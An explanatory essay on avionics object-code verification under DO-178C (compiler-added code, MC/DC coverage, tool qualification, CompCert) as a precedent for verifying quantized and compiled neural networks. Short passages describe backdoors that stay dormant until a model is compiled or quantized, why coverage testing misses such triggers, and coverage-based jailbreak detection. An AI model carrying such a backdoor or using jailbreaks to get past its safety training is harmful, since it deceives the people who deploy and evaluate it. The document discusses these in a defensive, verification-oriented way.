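# Object-code verification in safety-critical software as a precedent for testing deployed neural networks

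## From source code to machine code, and from trained model to deployed model

Object-code verification means checking the machine instructions that a compiler produces, in addition to the source code that programmers write and review. It is used in safety-critical industries, above all aviation, where regulators expect it for software whose failure could bring down an aircraft. The processor runs the compiled instructions rather than the source code, and those instructions can contain things that the source lacks.

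Trained neural networks are also translated before they reach users. Developers run most evaluations on the reference checkpoint, the trained model at its original numerical precision. But cars and data centres often run a deployed artifact, which is the same model after export to another file format, quantization (storing its numbers with fewer bits) and compilation for particular hardware. Evidence about the checkpoint may not carry over to the artifact, and avionics engineers have worked on a similar problem for decades.

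### One line of Ada

Building a C program takes four steps, described in *Source code to object code traceability* by LDRA, which sells testing tools for safety-critical software. A preprocessor strips the comments and expands abbreviations. The compiler then turns the result into assembly code, a readable notation in which each instruction stands for one machine instruction. An assembler converts that into object code, and a linker joins the object files and any libraries into one executable. Programs in Ada, a language common in avionics, need no preprocessor but are otherwise built in much the same way.

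Consider an Ada function whose whole body is `return A rem B`, the remainder when A is divided by B. For 83 and 13 the answer is 5. In AdaCore's *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study* (2016), engineers at the compiler maker AdaCore built this function for a PowerPC processor, with moderate optimization and with all of the language's run-time checks switched off. The executable contains these instructions:

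| Machine code | Effect |
|---|---|
| 2f 84 ff ff | Compare B with −1 |
| 41 9e 00 14 | If they are equal, jump 20 bytes ahead |
| 7d 23 23 d6 | Divide A by B, dropping the fraction |
| 7c 89 21 d6 | Multiply the quotient by B |
| 7c 64 18 50 | Subtract the product from A |
| 4e 80 00 20 | Return to the caller |
| 38 60 00 00 | Set the result to 0 (the jump lands here) |
| 4e 80 00 20 | Return to the caller |

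A reader of the source would expect the division, multiplication and subtraction, but not the comparison and the jump. The compiler added those because dividing the smallest 32-bit integer, −2,147,483,648, by −1 gives a number one larger than the largest 32-bit integer. Division by −1 always leaves a remainder of 0, so for that divisor the extra branch skips the division and returns 0. A test that calls the function with 83 and 13 executes the only statement in the source, yet two of the eight instructions never run. When the declared types rule out negative operands, the compiler omits the branch, so the same operator compiles differently in different places.

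Range checks are a more familiar example of code that the compiler adds. *AdaCore Technologies for Airborne Software* (Pothon and Ochem, 2025) gives the example of a variable declared to hold integers from 1 to 100. Assigning N to it normally adds a run-time check on N and an error path, neither of which is visible in the assignment. AdaCore had disabled such checks, but the branch in the remainder function still appeared.

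Linking can add whole routines to a program. AdaCore's toolchain links in standard libraries implicitly unless a developer passes an option to forbid it. Compiled code can also call routines that no source line names. AdaCore lists these calls in an index and recommends that developers name each library explicitly so that they know which libraries need certification evidence.

Compilation can also remove structure that was in the source code. One of the study's samples has an `if` statement inside two nested blocks. It compiles to four instructions with no jump, because the processor computes a sum every time and then selects whether to use it. Another sample adds the same two numbers to a running total on each pass through an inner loop. The compiler adds the two numbers once, multiplies the result by the number of passes, and leaves an inner loop that only counts. This is safe because the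 total is an 8-bit integer that wraps around at 256, and in that arithmetic repeated addition and multiplication always give the same result.

C and C++ compilers may make such changes under the "as-if" rule, which lets them emit any code whose observable behaviour matches that of the program as written. LDRA points out that because neither language accounts for memory corruption, an optimizer may treat a programmer's check for corrupted memory as unreachable and delete it. LDRA sells a product in this area, but its point follows from the rule itself.

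Rearranging integer sums is harmless in a way that rearranging fractions is not. Computers hold fractions in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after each operation. Take 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1 in single precision, which keeps 24 significant bits:

(100,000,000 + (−100,000,000)) + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + ((−100,000,000) + 1) = 0

In the second line, the inner sum should be −99,999,999. Single-precision numbers of that size lie 8 apart, so the processor rounds the sum to −100,000,000 and the 1 is lost. Because changing the order of additions can change the result in this way, the widely used compiler GCC keeps floating-point additions in their written order by default. Neural-network software often reorders them, because much of its speed comes from splitting long sums across many processing units.

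### The path of a trained model

*Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) describes the usual route from training to use. Developers train a model in one framework, such as PyTorch, and export a description of it in an exchange format. A deployment framework then imports the description and assigns the operations to the available processors, typically at runtime. Gauffriau and colleagues, who work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, object to this route for safety-critical use because outsiders can see little of what the deployment framework computes and where, and because the process introduces small changes to the model.

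Their example is LeNet-5, a small image classifier. In the exchange format they favour, it consists of a text file listing thirteen operations and a set of files holding raw numbers. The first operation is a convolution that slides six 5×5 filters over a 32×32 image. A later one, max pooling, moves a window across a grid and keeps the largest number at each position. If the window does not fit the grid exactly, the framework pads the border with extra cells. An export can go wrong here because the "same" setting in Keras, another training framework, pads only the right and bottom, while a padding of 1 in PyTorch applies to all four sides.

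On a 3×3 grid holding the numbers 1 to 9 in reading order, with a 2×2 window that moves two cells at a time, Keras's rule gives 5, 6, 8, 9 and PyTorch's gives 1, 3, 7, 9. Both outputs are 2×2 grids, so checking only the dimensions would not reveal the difference. Gauffriau and colleagues conclude that a valid conversion needs an explicit padding layer before the pooling.

Quantization comes next, or sometimes happens on the fly inside the deployment framework. In its simplest form it picks a step size s for a group of weights and replaces each weight w by a small integer:

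stored integer q = round(w / s)

recovered value = s × q

Suppose the largest weight in the group has magnitude 0.635 and the format allows integers from −127 to 127, which fit in 8 bits. Then the step size s is 0.635 / 127 = 0.005. A weight of 0.1234 is stored as round(24.68) = 25 and recovered as 0.125, an error of 0.0016. Rounding changes each weight in the group by at most half a step. With 4 bits and integers from −7 to 7, the step grows to about 0.0907. The same weight is then stored as 1 and recovered as about 0.0907, which is about a quarter too small.

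Across thousands of weights, these rounding errors partly cancel, and average accuracy may hardly change. But when the model's top two answers for an input have nearly equal scores, a small shift can reverse their order. Rounding also discards information. In the 8-bit example, every weight between 0.1225 and 0.1275 is stored as 25, so many different checkpoints quantize to the same artifact.

A deep-learning compiler then turns the model's graph of operations into optimized code for a particular chip. It may merge neighbouring operations, choose among ready-made routines and change the order in which numbers are added. The compiled model's outputs will therefore often differ from the checkpoint's in the last few digits, even if the compiler is correct.

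All of this happens by accident or for speed, but someone could also exploit it on purpose. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a particular input pattern, the trigger, is present. Researchers have built models whose backdoor stays dormant in the checkpoint until someone compiles or quantizes the model.

### DO-178C

The aviation side of the comparison rests mostly on one document, DO-178C. RTCA, an American standards body, developed it jointly with its European counterpart, EUROCAE, and issued it in December 2011. EUROCAE published the European edition, *Software considerations in airborne systems and equipment certification* (2012), as ED-12C. According to Pothon and Ochem, DO-178C is the primary document that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), its European counterpart EASA and Transport Canada use to approve commercial aerospace systems that depend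 on software.

DO-178C has no legal force of its own. The FAA's advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one way, but not the only way, to show that software meets the airworthiness regulations. The matching European document, EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), takes the same position, treats DO-178C and its European edition, ED-12C, as equivalent, and adds that any alternative must ensure an equivalent level of software safety. In practice, a company that chooses another method must prove that it is as good.

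DO-178C sets objectives and leaves the choice of methods largely to the developer. The number of objectives depends on the software's assurance level, which is determined by the worst effect a software fault could have on the aircraft.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
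| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety, possibly serious or fatal injuries | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: a much smaller safety margin or a much heavier crew workload | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: for instance, a routine change of flight plan | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

"With independence" means that the person who checks an item must not be the person who wrote it. Most of the added burden comes in the step from Level D to Level C. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, and one of them concerns code that the compiler adds.

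The standard uses the word "verification" far more often than "testing". AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards*, a guide from a maker of program-analysis tools, quotes the reason: "Testing, in general, cannot show the absence of errors." Verification therefore combines reviews, analyses and tests. People review the requirements, the design and the source code. Testing only compares the executable object code (the loadable program that the linker produces) with the requirements. The expected results must come from the requirements, because a tester who worked them out from the source code would carry any mistake in it into the test. Pothon and Ochem add that developers may run most tests on an emulator but must run some on the target computer, because certain errors may show up only there.

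Tests derived from the requirements generally reveal when a program lacks a required function, but they generally miss functions that no requirement calls for. Chilenski and Kurtz (2007) illustrate this in *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report*, a study Boeing carried out for the FAA, by drawing requirements and program as two overlapping regions. To find the extra functions, engineers measure structural coverage, which means looking for parts of the program that the tests never exercised.

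The paper then distinguishes five artifacts: high-level requirements, design, source code, object code and executable object code. A function can be present in or absent from each, which makes 32 combinations. In one of them, the function exists only in the executable object code, so a reviewer could read the other four artifacts in full without finding it. The neural-network equivalent is a backdoor that becomes active only when the trained model is translated into its deployed form.

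### What counts as the source of a neural network

In this analogy, the checkpoint corresponds to source code and the deployed artifact to executable object code. Export, quantization and deep-learning compilation correspond to compiling and linking. If the analogy holds, evaluators should test the artifact itself, on the hardware that will run it, and account for whatever those steps added or changed.

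"Source" is ambiguous for a neural network. It could mean the checkpoint, or it could mean the training data and training code, since people write and collect those and would edit them to get a different model.

If the trained checkpoint is treated as the counterpart of source code, the translation problem is well defined, because the checkpoint specifies a mathematical function and engineers can test how closely the deployed model computes it. They also have an advantage over engineers in avionics, whose source code must be compiled before it can run. A checkpoint already runs in its training framework, so they can feed the same inputs to the checkpoint and the deployed model and compare the outputs (back-to-back testing). The checkpoint's outputs are not a perfect reference, since they depend on the framework's own routines and order of addition. Requiring the two sets of outputs to match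 to the last digit will often be unrealistic, so someone has to choose a tolerance.

This reading cannot provide an equivalent of source-code review, in which an avionics engineer reads the source and judges whether it meets the requirements. An engineer can review LeNet-5's thirteen operations this way, but not its weights, which determine what it recognises. A perfect match between artifact and checkpoint would show that the translation was faithful, but not that the checkpoint was any good. A backdoor already in the checkpoint would still be in the artifact.

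If we instead treat the training data and code as the source, training is the compiler and the checkpoint is the compiled product, which nobody can read. The avionics methods work much less well under this comparison. An engineer can use a language definition to show that a particular compiler output is wrong, but no comparable definition fixes which weights a dataset should produce. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting values generally end with different weights. No one can trace an individual weight to the line of code or training example that accounts for it, so by avionics standards practically the whole checkpoint would count as untraceable code. Testing against requirements remains possible, but verification would have to rely on it almost entirely, and requirements for a general-purpose model are hard to write.

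The draft aviation standard ED-324/ARP 6983, a joint European and American document discussed by Gauffriau and colleagues, covers dataset composition and model design as well as implementation. Its central objective for implementation is semantics preservation, which means that the embedded hardware should reproduce what the trained model computed in the training framework. The trained model serves as the source code for this stage, and evidence that it is fit for its purpose has to come from the work on data and design.

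## The avionics rule for code that the compiler adds

DO-178C adds two objectives at Level A. One is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a strict measure of how thoroughly tests exercise a program's logic. The other is objective 9 of Table A-7: "Verification of additional code, that cannot be traced to Source Code, is achieved." Under paragraph 6.4.4.2b, if a compiler, linker or other tool generates code in Level A software that does not trace directly to source statements, the developer should perform additional verification to establish that this code is correct.

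A note to the paragraph defines such code as code that introduces branches or side effects that a reader of the source would not immediately see. The comparison and jump in the Ada remainder function fit this definition, but the multiplication and subtraction do not, because the processor uses them to compute the remainder and any test that runs the source statement runs them too.

### How the wording changed

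The rule goes back to DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the standard, where it had a different wording.

| | DO-178B (1992) | DO-178C (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Where developers may measure structural coverage | On the source code, "unless" the software is Level A and the compiler generates untraceable code | On the source code, object code or executable object code |
| Tools whose additions count | The compiler | The compiler, the linker or any other means |
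| What makes code untraceable | One example: an array-bounds check | Branches or side effects not apparent in the source |
| Entry in the tables of objectives | None | Objective 9 of Table A-7 |

Many readers took the word "unless" to mean that they should measure coverage on the object code at Level A. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a guide to the revision, nobody had intended that. The new text lets developers measure coverage on whichever form of the code they prefer, and makes checking the added code a separate requirement that always applies.

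The old rule was also easy to overlook, because it appeared in the body of DO-178B but not in its tables of objectives. Morton calls it a "hidden objective" in *Object Code Verification and DO-178C Objective A7-9*, a tool vendor's white paper from 2016. He reports that the revision committee thought it had to add the objective to the tables because parts of the industry had resisted the rule.

The activity's usual name, source-to-object traceability, is misleading, and the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), written for the agency's own engineers, calls it incorrect. Engineers find the added code by tracing, but the objective is to show that the code is correct. The FAA document describes the subject as "test coverage" of unexpected code, which is not quite right either. As Rapita Systems, another tool vendor, points out, a test suite could cover 100% of a program while every one of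 its tests failed. The company's *Unlocking DO-178C Compliance Webinar* (2024) attributes the confusion partly to the standard's layout, which puts a correctness requirement under an objective about coverage.

### What the rule does not require

For Level A software, DO-178C requires developers to verify only the object code that does not trace directly to the source. According to Morton, they must identify the code that the tools introduced, then verify its form and function by review, analysis or test. Contrary to a common belief, they need not verify all of the object code line by line. Even LDRA, which sells a tool for measuring object-code coverage, acknowledges that the standard does not require such coverage.

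The rule is also separate from the duty, at Levels A to D, to test the executable against its requirements, partly on the target computer. These tests would expose a compiler error that turned an addition into a subtraction, provided at least one test depended on the sum. Objective 9 covers code that the compiler adds and that these tests are not designed to exercise.

Likewise, a team could evaluate a deployed neural network thoroughly and still never check individually what export, quantization and compilation added to it.

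### The CAST-12 procedure

DO-178C does not prescribe a way to find the added code. Developers have relied instead on CAST-12, a position paper that the Certification Authorities Software Team completed in December 2002. The team was a group of civil aviation officials from Asia, Europe and the Americas. The paper is no longer publicly available, as Rapita Systems noted in a 2014 blog post, but Morton quotes from its procedures and AdaCore used it to guide its traceability study.

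CAST-12 allowed engineers to compare the complete source code with the compiler's assembly listing by hand. For a large program this is slow, so most developers work from samples instead:

1. Fix the compiler version, the compiler options and the coding standard.
2. Write short programs that use every language construct the coding standard permits, including realistic combinations.
3. Compile them and compare the output with the source, looking especially for unexpected jumps and calls.
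4. Write requirements for each piece of added code, and verify the code against them.
5. Once the real software is finished, confirm that the samples were representative of it.

The results hold only for one compiler and one set of options. Morton observes that companies often cite this as a reason not to update a compiler, even when the old one has known problems. Sampling also assumes that the compiler translates a construct the same way wherever it occurs, which is not always true, as with the remainder operator. Engineers can avoid that assumption by examining the actual build, but Rapita Systems notes that they then have to repeat the work whenever the source or the options change. As a compromise, the company suggests sampling the riskiest constructs early and examining the actual build at the end.

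CAST-12 accepted a comparison between source code and assembly listings. This is out of date because a listing shows the program before linking, and DO-178C also covers linkers and other tools. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* therefore concludes that developers must at least analyse how those tools affect the execution paths in the final executable. DO-248C, the standard's companion volume of questions and discussion papers, still deals only with compilers.

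### An array-bounds check, step by step

Suppose an Ada program has an array called `Readings` with ten elements, numbered 1 to 10, and contains the statement `X := Readings (I);`. The language requires an error at run time if I lies outside that range. With run-time checks switched on, a compiler might generate these steps:

1. Subtract 1 from I to get an offset.
2. Compare the offset with 9, treating both as unsigned numbers.
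3. If the offset is larger, jump to an error routine.
4. Otherwise, load the element at that offset and store it in X.

One comparison checks both ends of the range. An index of 11 gives an offset of 10, which is too large. An index of 0 gives an offset of −1, which becomes 4,294,967,295 when its 32 bits are read as an unsigned number, so it is also too large.

The source statement contains no decision, so a single test with I = 4 covers it completely, but that test never takes the jump. To verify the added code, Morton would have a reviewer confirm that the limits in the object code match the array's limits and that the code compares the right index variable with them. Here, the reviewer would check that 9 is the offset of the last element and that the compared value comes from I. An engineer who prefers to test would try I = 1 and I = 10, which should succeed, and I = 0 and I = 11, which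 should reach the error routine.

The error routine also needs evidence. In AdaCore's toolchain, raising an exception can trigger a developer-supplied "last chance handler", which must terminate or suspend the running thread.

In a well-designed program, the check may be impossible to trigger because the surrounding code keeps I between 1 and 10. Morton considers this preferable. The rule requires the added code to be correct but does not require a test to execute it, so reviewing the instructions is enough. Alternatively, engineers can compile the same construct into a separate program and test it there.

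### What AdaCore's study found

AdaCore applied the sampling method to one compiler, GNAT Pro 7.4.3. Its engineers went through the Ada 2012 reference manual section by section and wrote 344 compilable samples, 11 of which combined several features. They counted object code as directly traceable if its structure matched the source closely enough for coverage measured on the source to apply to the object code as well.

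Where it did not, they wrote requirements for the added code, derived tests from them, ran the tests on an emulator and recorded which instructions executed. They carried out 48 of these additional verifications and found no deviation from the expected behaviour. The 11 combined samples revealed no traceability problem that the simpler ones had missed.

For the remainder operator, the engineers wrote four requirements and six tests. Two of the tests divide by −1, and with these included, the tests run all eight instructions. The related operator `mod`, whose result takes the sign of the divisor, is also a single expression in the source, but it compiles to 22 instructions with four conditional jumps. The compiler also adds a branch to left and right shifts of an 8-bit number, which returns 0 if the shift is more than 7 places.

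One of the written requirements for `mod` is wrong, and the study does not mention it. For a positive x and a divisor y below −1, the requirement gives the result as y − (x mod −y). For 83 and −13 that is −13 − 5 = −18, which is impossible because the result must be smaller in magnitude than the divisor. The compiled code returns the correct answer, −8, and passes the corresponding test, which expects that value. Yet the study reports that all requirements were tested and verified. The error did no harm here, but it shows how much this method depends on people writing good requirements by hand for code that the compiler adds.

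The study is deliberately narrow. Its samples contain no bounds check like the one above because the language's run-time checks were switched off. Developers can rely on the results only if they use the same compiler version and options and follow the same restrictions.

In a report published four years before DO-178C, Chilenski and Kurtz questioned whether the rule should stop at Level A. Compilers for object-oriented languages add much more code. In Java, for example, a `finally` block should run however the program leaves a section of code. The compiled programs they examined either repeated the block at each exit or jumped to a shared copy from each one. If a compiler missed an exit, the error would not be visible in the source. For object-oriented software, they recommended either measuring coverage on both source and object code or extending source-to-object traceability to Levels B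 and C. DO-178C kept the rule at Level A.

### Statement, decision and MC/DC coverage

Structural coverage also becomes stricter as the assurance level rises. Take an invented rule for when a pilot may use reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing:

(A or B) and C

A means that the left wheels carry weight, B that the right wheels carry weight, and C that the pilot has pulled the lever. If the decision is true, the program executes a statement that allows reverse thrust.

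Level C software needs statement coverage, meaning that every statement runs at least once. One test in which the decision is true is enough. Level B needs decision coverage, so the tests must make the decision come out both true and false, which takes two tests. Level A needs MC/DC, for which the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests achieve this:

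| Test | A | B | C | Reverse thrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | true | allowed |
| 2 | false | false | true | refused |
| 3 | false | true | true | allowed |
| 4 | true | false | false | refused |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 2 and 3 only in B, and tests 1 and 4 only in C. The outcome differs within each pair. With ten separate conditions, MC/DC needs at least 11 tests, whereas testing every combination would take 1,024.

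### Why covering every object-code branch can fall short

Object code has conditional jumps instead of decisions. With short-circuit evaluation, a program checks the conditions one at a time and stops once the outcome is settled, so the reverse-thrust decision becomes three conditional jumps, one for each condition. Object-branch coverage requires the tests to include cases where each jump is taken and cases where it is not. Several companies proposed to regulators that object-branch coverage should count as MC/DC. A discussion paper in DO-248B, an earlier edition of the companion volume, suggested that it could for short-circuit logic.

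Chilenski and Kurtz disproved this in general with a decision of exactly the form above. Three tests can cover all its branches:

| Test | A | B | C | Reverse thrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | false | false | false (not evaluated) | refused |
| Q | false | true | false | refused |
| R | true | true (not evaluated) | true | allowed |

Across the tests, the processor evaluates each of A, B and C as true at least once and as false at least once. But the result stays the same when B changes between P and Q, so the tests never show that B can affect it. This is possible because the processor can reach C through either A or B, and the tests try C as true on one route and as false on the other.

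If a programmer inverted B by mistake and wrote (A or not B) and C, tests P, Q and R would still give the expected results and cover every branch. But the faulty program would allow reverse thrust in flight, with no weight on either set of wheels, if the pilot pulled the lever. Test 2 in the MC/DC set checks this case and would expose the mistake.

The two measures coincide for decisions with one condition and for short-circuit decisions with two, as long as the coverage tool recognises every condition. With three conditions, they still require the same tests for a plain chain of "and" operators, but not when an "or" is to the left of an "and", as in the example, or an "and" is to the left of an "or". The two measures require the same number of tests for 75% of three-condition expressions, but for only 12% of those with six.

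Chilenski and Kurtz compared MC/DC with object-branch coverage by planting seven different faults in each three-condition expression and trying every suitable set of four tests. They counted a fault as detected if a result changed or if the tests no longer met the coverage criterion. The MC/DC sets detected every fault. The object-branch sets detected 96% overall, but the worst of them detected only 71%. With four conditions, the overall figure for object-branch coverage fell to 93%. The remedy is to work out from the source code which pairs of tests show each condition's independent effect, and confirm that those tests ran.

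Whether complete object-branch coverage exposes a bug also depends on the compiler. *Toward Rigorous Object-Code Coverage Criteria* (Byun, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) describes a short C function that turns exam grades into messages. It handles the letters a, b, c, d and f, but given an e it reads memory from before the start of its message table. Without optimization, the function compiles to five conditional jumps, and covering them takes six tests, one of which is e. When the compiler optimizes for size, it replaces four of the jumps with arithmetic. Two tests then cover the remaining jump, and neither has to be e. Coverage is complete in both cases, but only the first set of tests is certain to include the input that triggers the bug.

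Their main experiment used five embedded control programs, including controllers for a microwave oven and an infusion pump. They created 250 faulty versions of each program, compiled the program with three compilers at five optimization levels, and built 40 test suites for each combination. Every suite reached the highest object-branch coverage available from a large pool of tests. The microwave program gave the clearest result. With the Clang compiler, the median suite detected 53% of the faulty versions without optimization and 28% at the third optimization level.

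The optimization level made a statistically significant difference in 11 of the 15 program-compiler pairs. All four exceptions involved CompCert, a formally verified compiler that optimizes less than the other two. The absolute percentages mean little, partly because some of the faulty versions may have behaved exactly like the original, but the comparison between optimization levels is sound.

Byun and colleagues also tried a broader criterion that counts other instructions whose effect depends on an earlier comparison, such as conditional moves. It raised the average detection rate for every program and compiler they tried, including by 16 percentage points for the microwave program under Clang, but the rate still depended on the optimization level. On a spacecraft-docking program, even suites built for ordinary object-branch coverage detected slightly more faults than MC/DC suites.

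At Level A, developers must therefore do some analysis of both source and object code, whichever they use to measure coverage. According to Rapita Systems, developers who measure coverage on object code must either map it back to the decisions in the source and show that the tests exercised all of them, or perform additional MC/DC testing. Developers who measure coverage on the source must find and verify the code that the compiler added.

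### What coverage could mean for a neural network

These measures provide little information about a dense neural network, in which every input passes through all the weights. Its compiled program consists largely of loops that multiply and add. ReLU, a common operation, replaces negative numbers with zero, which a processor can do with a "maximum" instruction and no jump. Processing a single image usually executes nearly all the code, whether or not the network classifies the image correctly.

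In some deployed models, however, the input determines which parts run. Mixture-of-experts models send each piece of text through only a few of their many sub-networks. Deployment software may also choose between ready-made routines based on input size, so a test set of short prompts might never run the routine for long ones. Ordinary coverage is useful in these cases, and developers can measure it by logging which sub-networks and routines the tests used.

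For the rest of the network, researchers looked for a substitute. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input pushes above a chosen threshold. It reported that a handful of inputs could execute all of a network's code while activating no more than about a third of its neurons. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) used a finer measure, which divides the range of values each neuron produced on the training data into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach.

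*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and Kroening, 2018) adapts MC/DC to neural networks. It treats a neuron in one layer as a condition and a neuron in the next layer as a decision. In the strictest version, two inputs cover such a pair if, from one input to the other, the first neuron switches on or off, the other neurons in its layer stay as they were, and the second neuron switches as a result. Two neighbouring layers of 1,000 neurons each contain a million such pairs.

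The resemblance to avionics is mostly one of form. An engineer can find the condition "the left wheels carry weight" in a requirement, so if tests never exercise it, the engineer can ask whether a test is missing or whether the code should be there. Nobody wrote a requirement for an individual neuron, so an engineer can't answer those questions about a neuron that stays below its threshold.

Experiments soon cast doubt on the coverage measures as well. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) used natural inputs and found no strong correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of misclassified inputs in it. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated test inputs to increase neuron coverage. The resulting test suites revealed fewer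 defects, contained less natural-looking inputs and were more biased towards particular classes.

*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary prompts with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The two produced clearly different coverage patterns, and a detector based on those patterns classified about 94% of prompts correctly. Coverage is therefore promising as a warning signal while a model is running. Avionics engineers, however, use coverage to judge whether a test set is complete, and this result does not show that a test set with high coverage is.

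Coverage testing is particularly weak at detecting backdoors in neural networks. In conventional code, a hidden function usually needs its own branch, and a coverage report will show that no test took it. In a dense network, the trigger passes through the same multiplications as any other input, and harmless inputs may activate the same neurons. A test set could therefore reach full neuron coverage without containing the trigger.

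A network's weights are data rather than code, but DO-178C also covers data. It allows developers to keep configuration values in separate files, called parameter data items. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* explains that requirements must define the structure of such a file, and that verification must confirm that its values are correct and that it contains nothing unintended. An engineer can justify a temperature limit this way, but can require only that a weight equal the value in the checkpoint, or that value rounded by a stated rule. This is still worth checking after an export, because it would reveal a damaged or altered file.

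Objective 9 carries over to neural networks better than coverage does. Engineers can compare the operations in the deployed artifact with those in the checkpoint and treat every extra one as added code with its own requirements and tests. Quantization can add an operation similar to the bounds check. Suppose the software stores a layer's outputs in the same 8-bit format as the weights in the earlier example, with a step of 0.005. An output of 0.8 would need the integer 160, but the software stores the maximum, 127, which represents 0.635. The checkpoint has no such limit. Tests never trigger the limit if all their outputs stay below 0.635 in magnitude, and because a processor can apply it without a jump, a branch-coverage report would not reveal the gap. Engineers have to notice the extra operation in the list and choose inputs that produce outputs beyond the limit.

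## Ways to trust a compiler: qualification, proof and checking each output

Objective 9 requires developers to check what the compiler added to their program. They could instead gather enough evidence about the compiler itself to stop checking its output. The aviation term for this is tool qualification. The rules are in DO-330, which RTCA and EUROCAE developed alongside DO-178C.

### When a tool needs qualification

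Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. Compilers normally don't need it, because developers test the compiled program against its requirements anyway. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper by the Forum for Aeronautical Software, an RTCA and EUROCAE user group, lists the source code compiler among the many tools that typical projects use without qualifying them.

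For tools that do need it, the level depends on the harm the tool could do and on the assurance level of the software. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains the scheme:

| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when its results also justify dropping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
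| Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 has 76 objectives and resembles the process for flight software. Most tools are at TQL-5, which has 14 objectives and requires no evidence about how the vendor developed the tool. A developer who wanted to skip verifying a compiler's output on Level A software would have to meet all 76 TQL-1 objectives for a specific aircraft system, because DO-330 does not grant a general approval.

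DO-330 does not apply objective 9 to the tools themselves. According to Pothon, the way DO-178B treated Level A development tools had raised concerns about untraceable object code inside them. DO-330 instead has developers identify and test the external components a tool relies on, such as file and memory routines. A compiler could therefore reach TQL-1 without anyone checking its own machine code for untraceable additions.

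The exemption of compilers from qualification depends on thorough testing of the executable. Many neural networks would not meet this condition. If a team evaluates the checkpoint and then ships a quantized and compiled artifact, nobody has verified the output of the exporter, the quantizer or the deep-learning compiler. Under the avionics rule, all three tools would need qualification.

### Cars, industry and railways

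ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, also considers how likely a project is to notice a tool's mistakes. Developers first rate the tool's impact. It is TI1 if a malfunction could neither introduce an error nor hide one, and TI2 otherwise. They then rate error detection, meaning their confidence that the rest of the process would prevent or catch the malfunction, as TD1 (high), TD2 (medium) or TD3 (low). Together the ratings give a tool confidence level:

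| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

TCL1 tools need no qualification. Suppose two suppliers use the same compiler for a brake controller. The compiler could introduce an error, so its impact is TI2. The first supplier runs every requirements-based test on the production binary, on the real controller, and compares the results with those of a desktop build. It can argue for TD1, and so for TCL1. The second supplier relies far more on the compiler, because it tests only the desktop build, which a different compiler produced. It would have to choose TD3, so the compiler needs qualification at TCL3.

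For the most safety-critical car functions, the standard recommends validating a TCL3 tool, or developing it to a safety standard, more strongly than relying on its good track record.

IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, and EN 50128, its railway counterpart, sort tools into classes T1 to T3. Compilers are in T3 because their output ends up in the executable. IEC 61508 requires evidence that a T3 tool conforms to its specification, or measures to control its failures. EN 50128 requires evidence that the tool's output is correct or that the developer would detect failures in it. This evidence can come from successful past use, validation, or redundant code built in a different way.

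### CompCert: proving the compiler

Qualification mostly produces evidence about how people built and tested a tool. CompCert, a C compiler that originated at the French research institute Inria, comes with a mathematical proof. In plain words, the theorem that Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018) state in *CompCert* is that if the compiler finishes without reporting an error, the compiled program will do only what the C source allows. The theorem covers the program's inputs and outputs and whether it stops, crashes or runs forever.

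The theorem has an exception for undefined behaviour, which is any operation to which the C standard gives no meaning. Suppose a program declares an array `t` with two elements, numbered 0 and 1, and then writes to `t[2]`. The compiled program might overwrite unused memory and finish normally, or overwrite a return address and jump somewhere unpredictable. The compiler might also delete the write. All three outcomes satisfy the theorem. Developers therefore need separate evidence that their source code contains no such errors. A static analyser can sometimes prove this.

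CompCert translates a program in 20 passes through 11 intermediate languages. For each pass, CompCert's developers proved that the steps of the translated program correspond to steps of the program before translation, and then they chained these proofs together. The proof took six person-years and 100,000 lines of Coq, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

CompCert's proof leaves out the preprocessor, parts of the parser, the assembler and the linker. To check the assembler and linker, CompCert includes a tool, Valex, which disassembles the finished executable and compares it with the assembly code CompCert generated. Valex also checks the sizes, initial values and locations of variables. The proof depends on a formal definition of C, which could be wrong. AbsInt, which sells CompCert, gives this as a reason to run a conventional test suite on a compiler that already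 has a proof.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues introduced Csmith, which generates random C programs free of undefined behaviour. If the same program gives different outputs when compiled with two compilers, at least one compiler is wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently generated wrong code for others.

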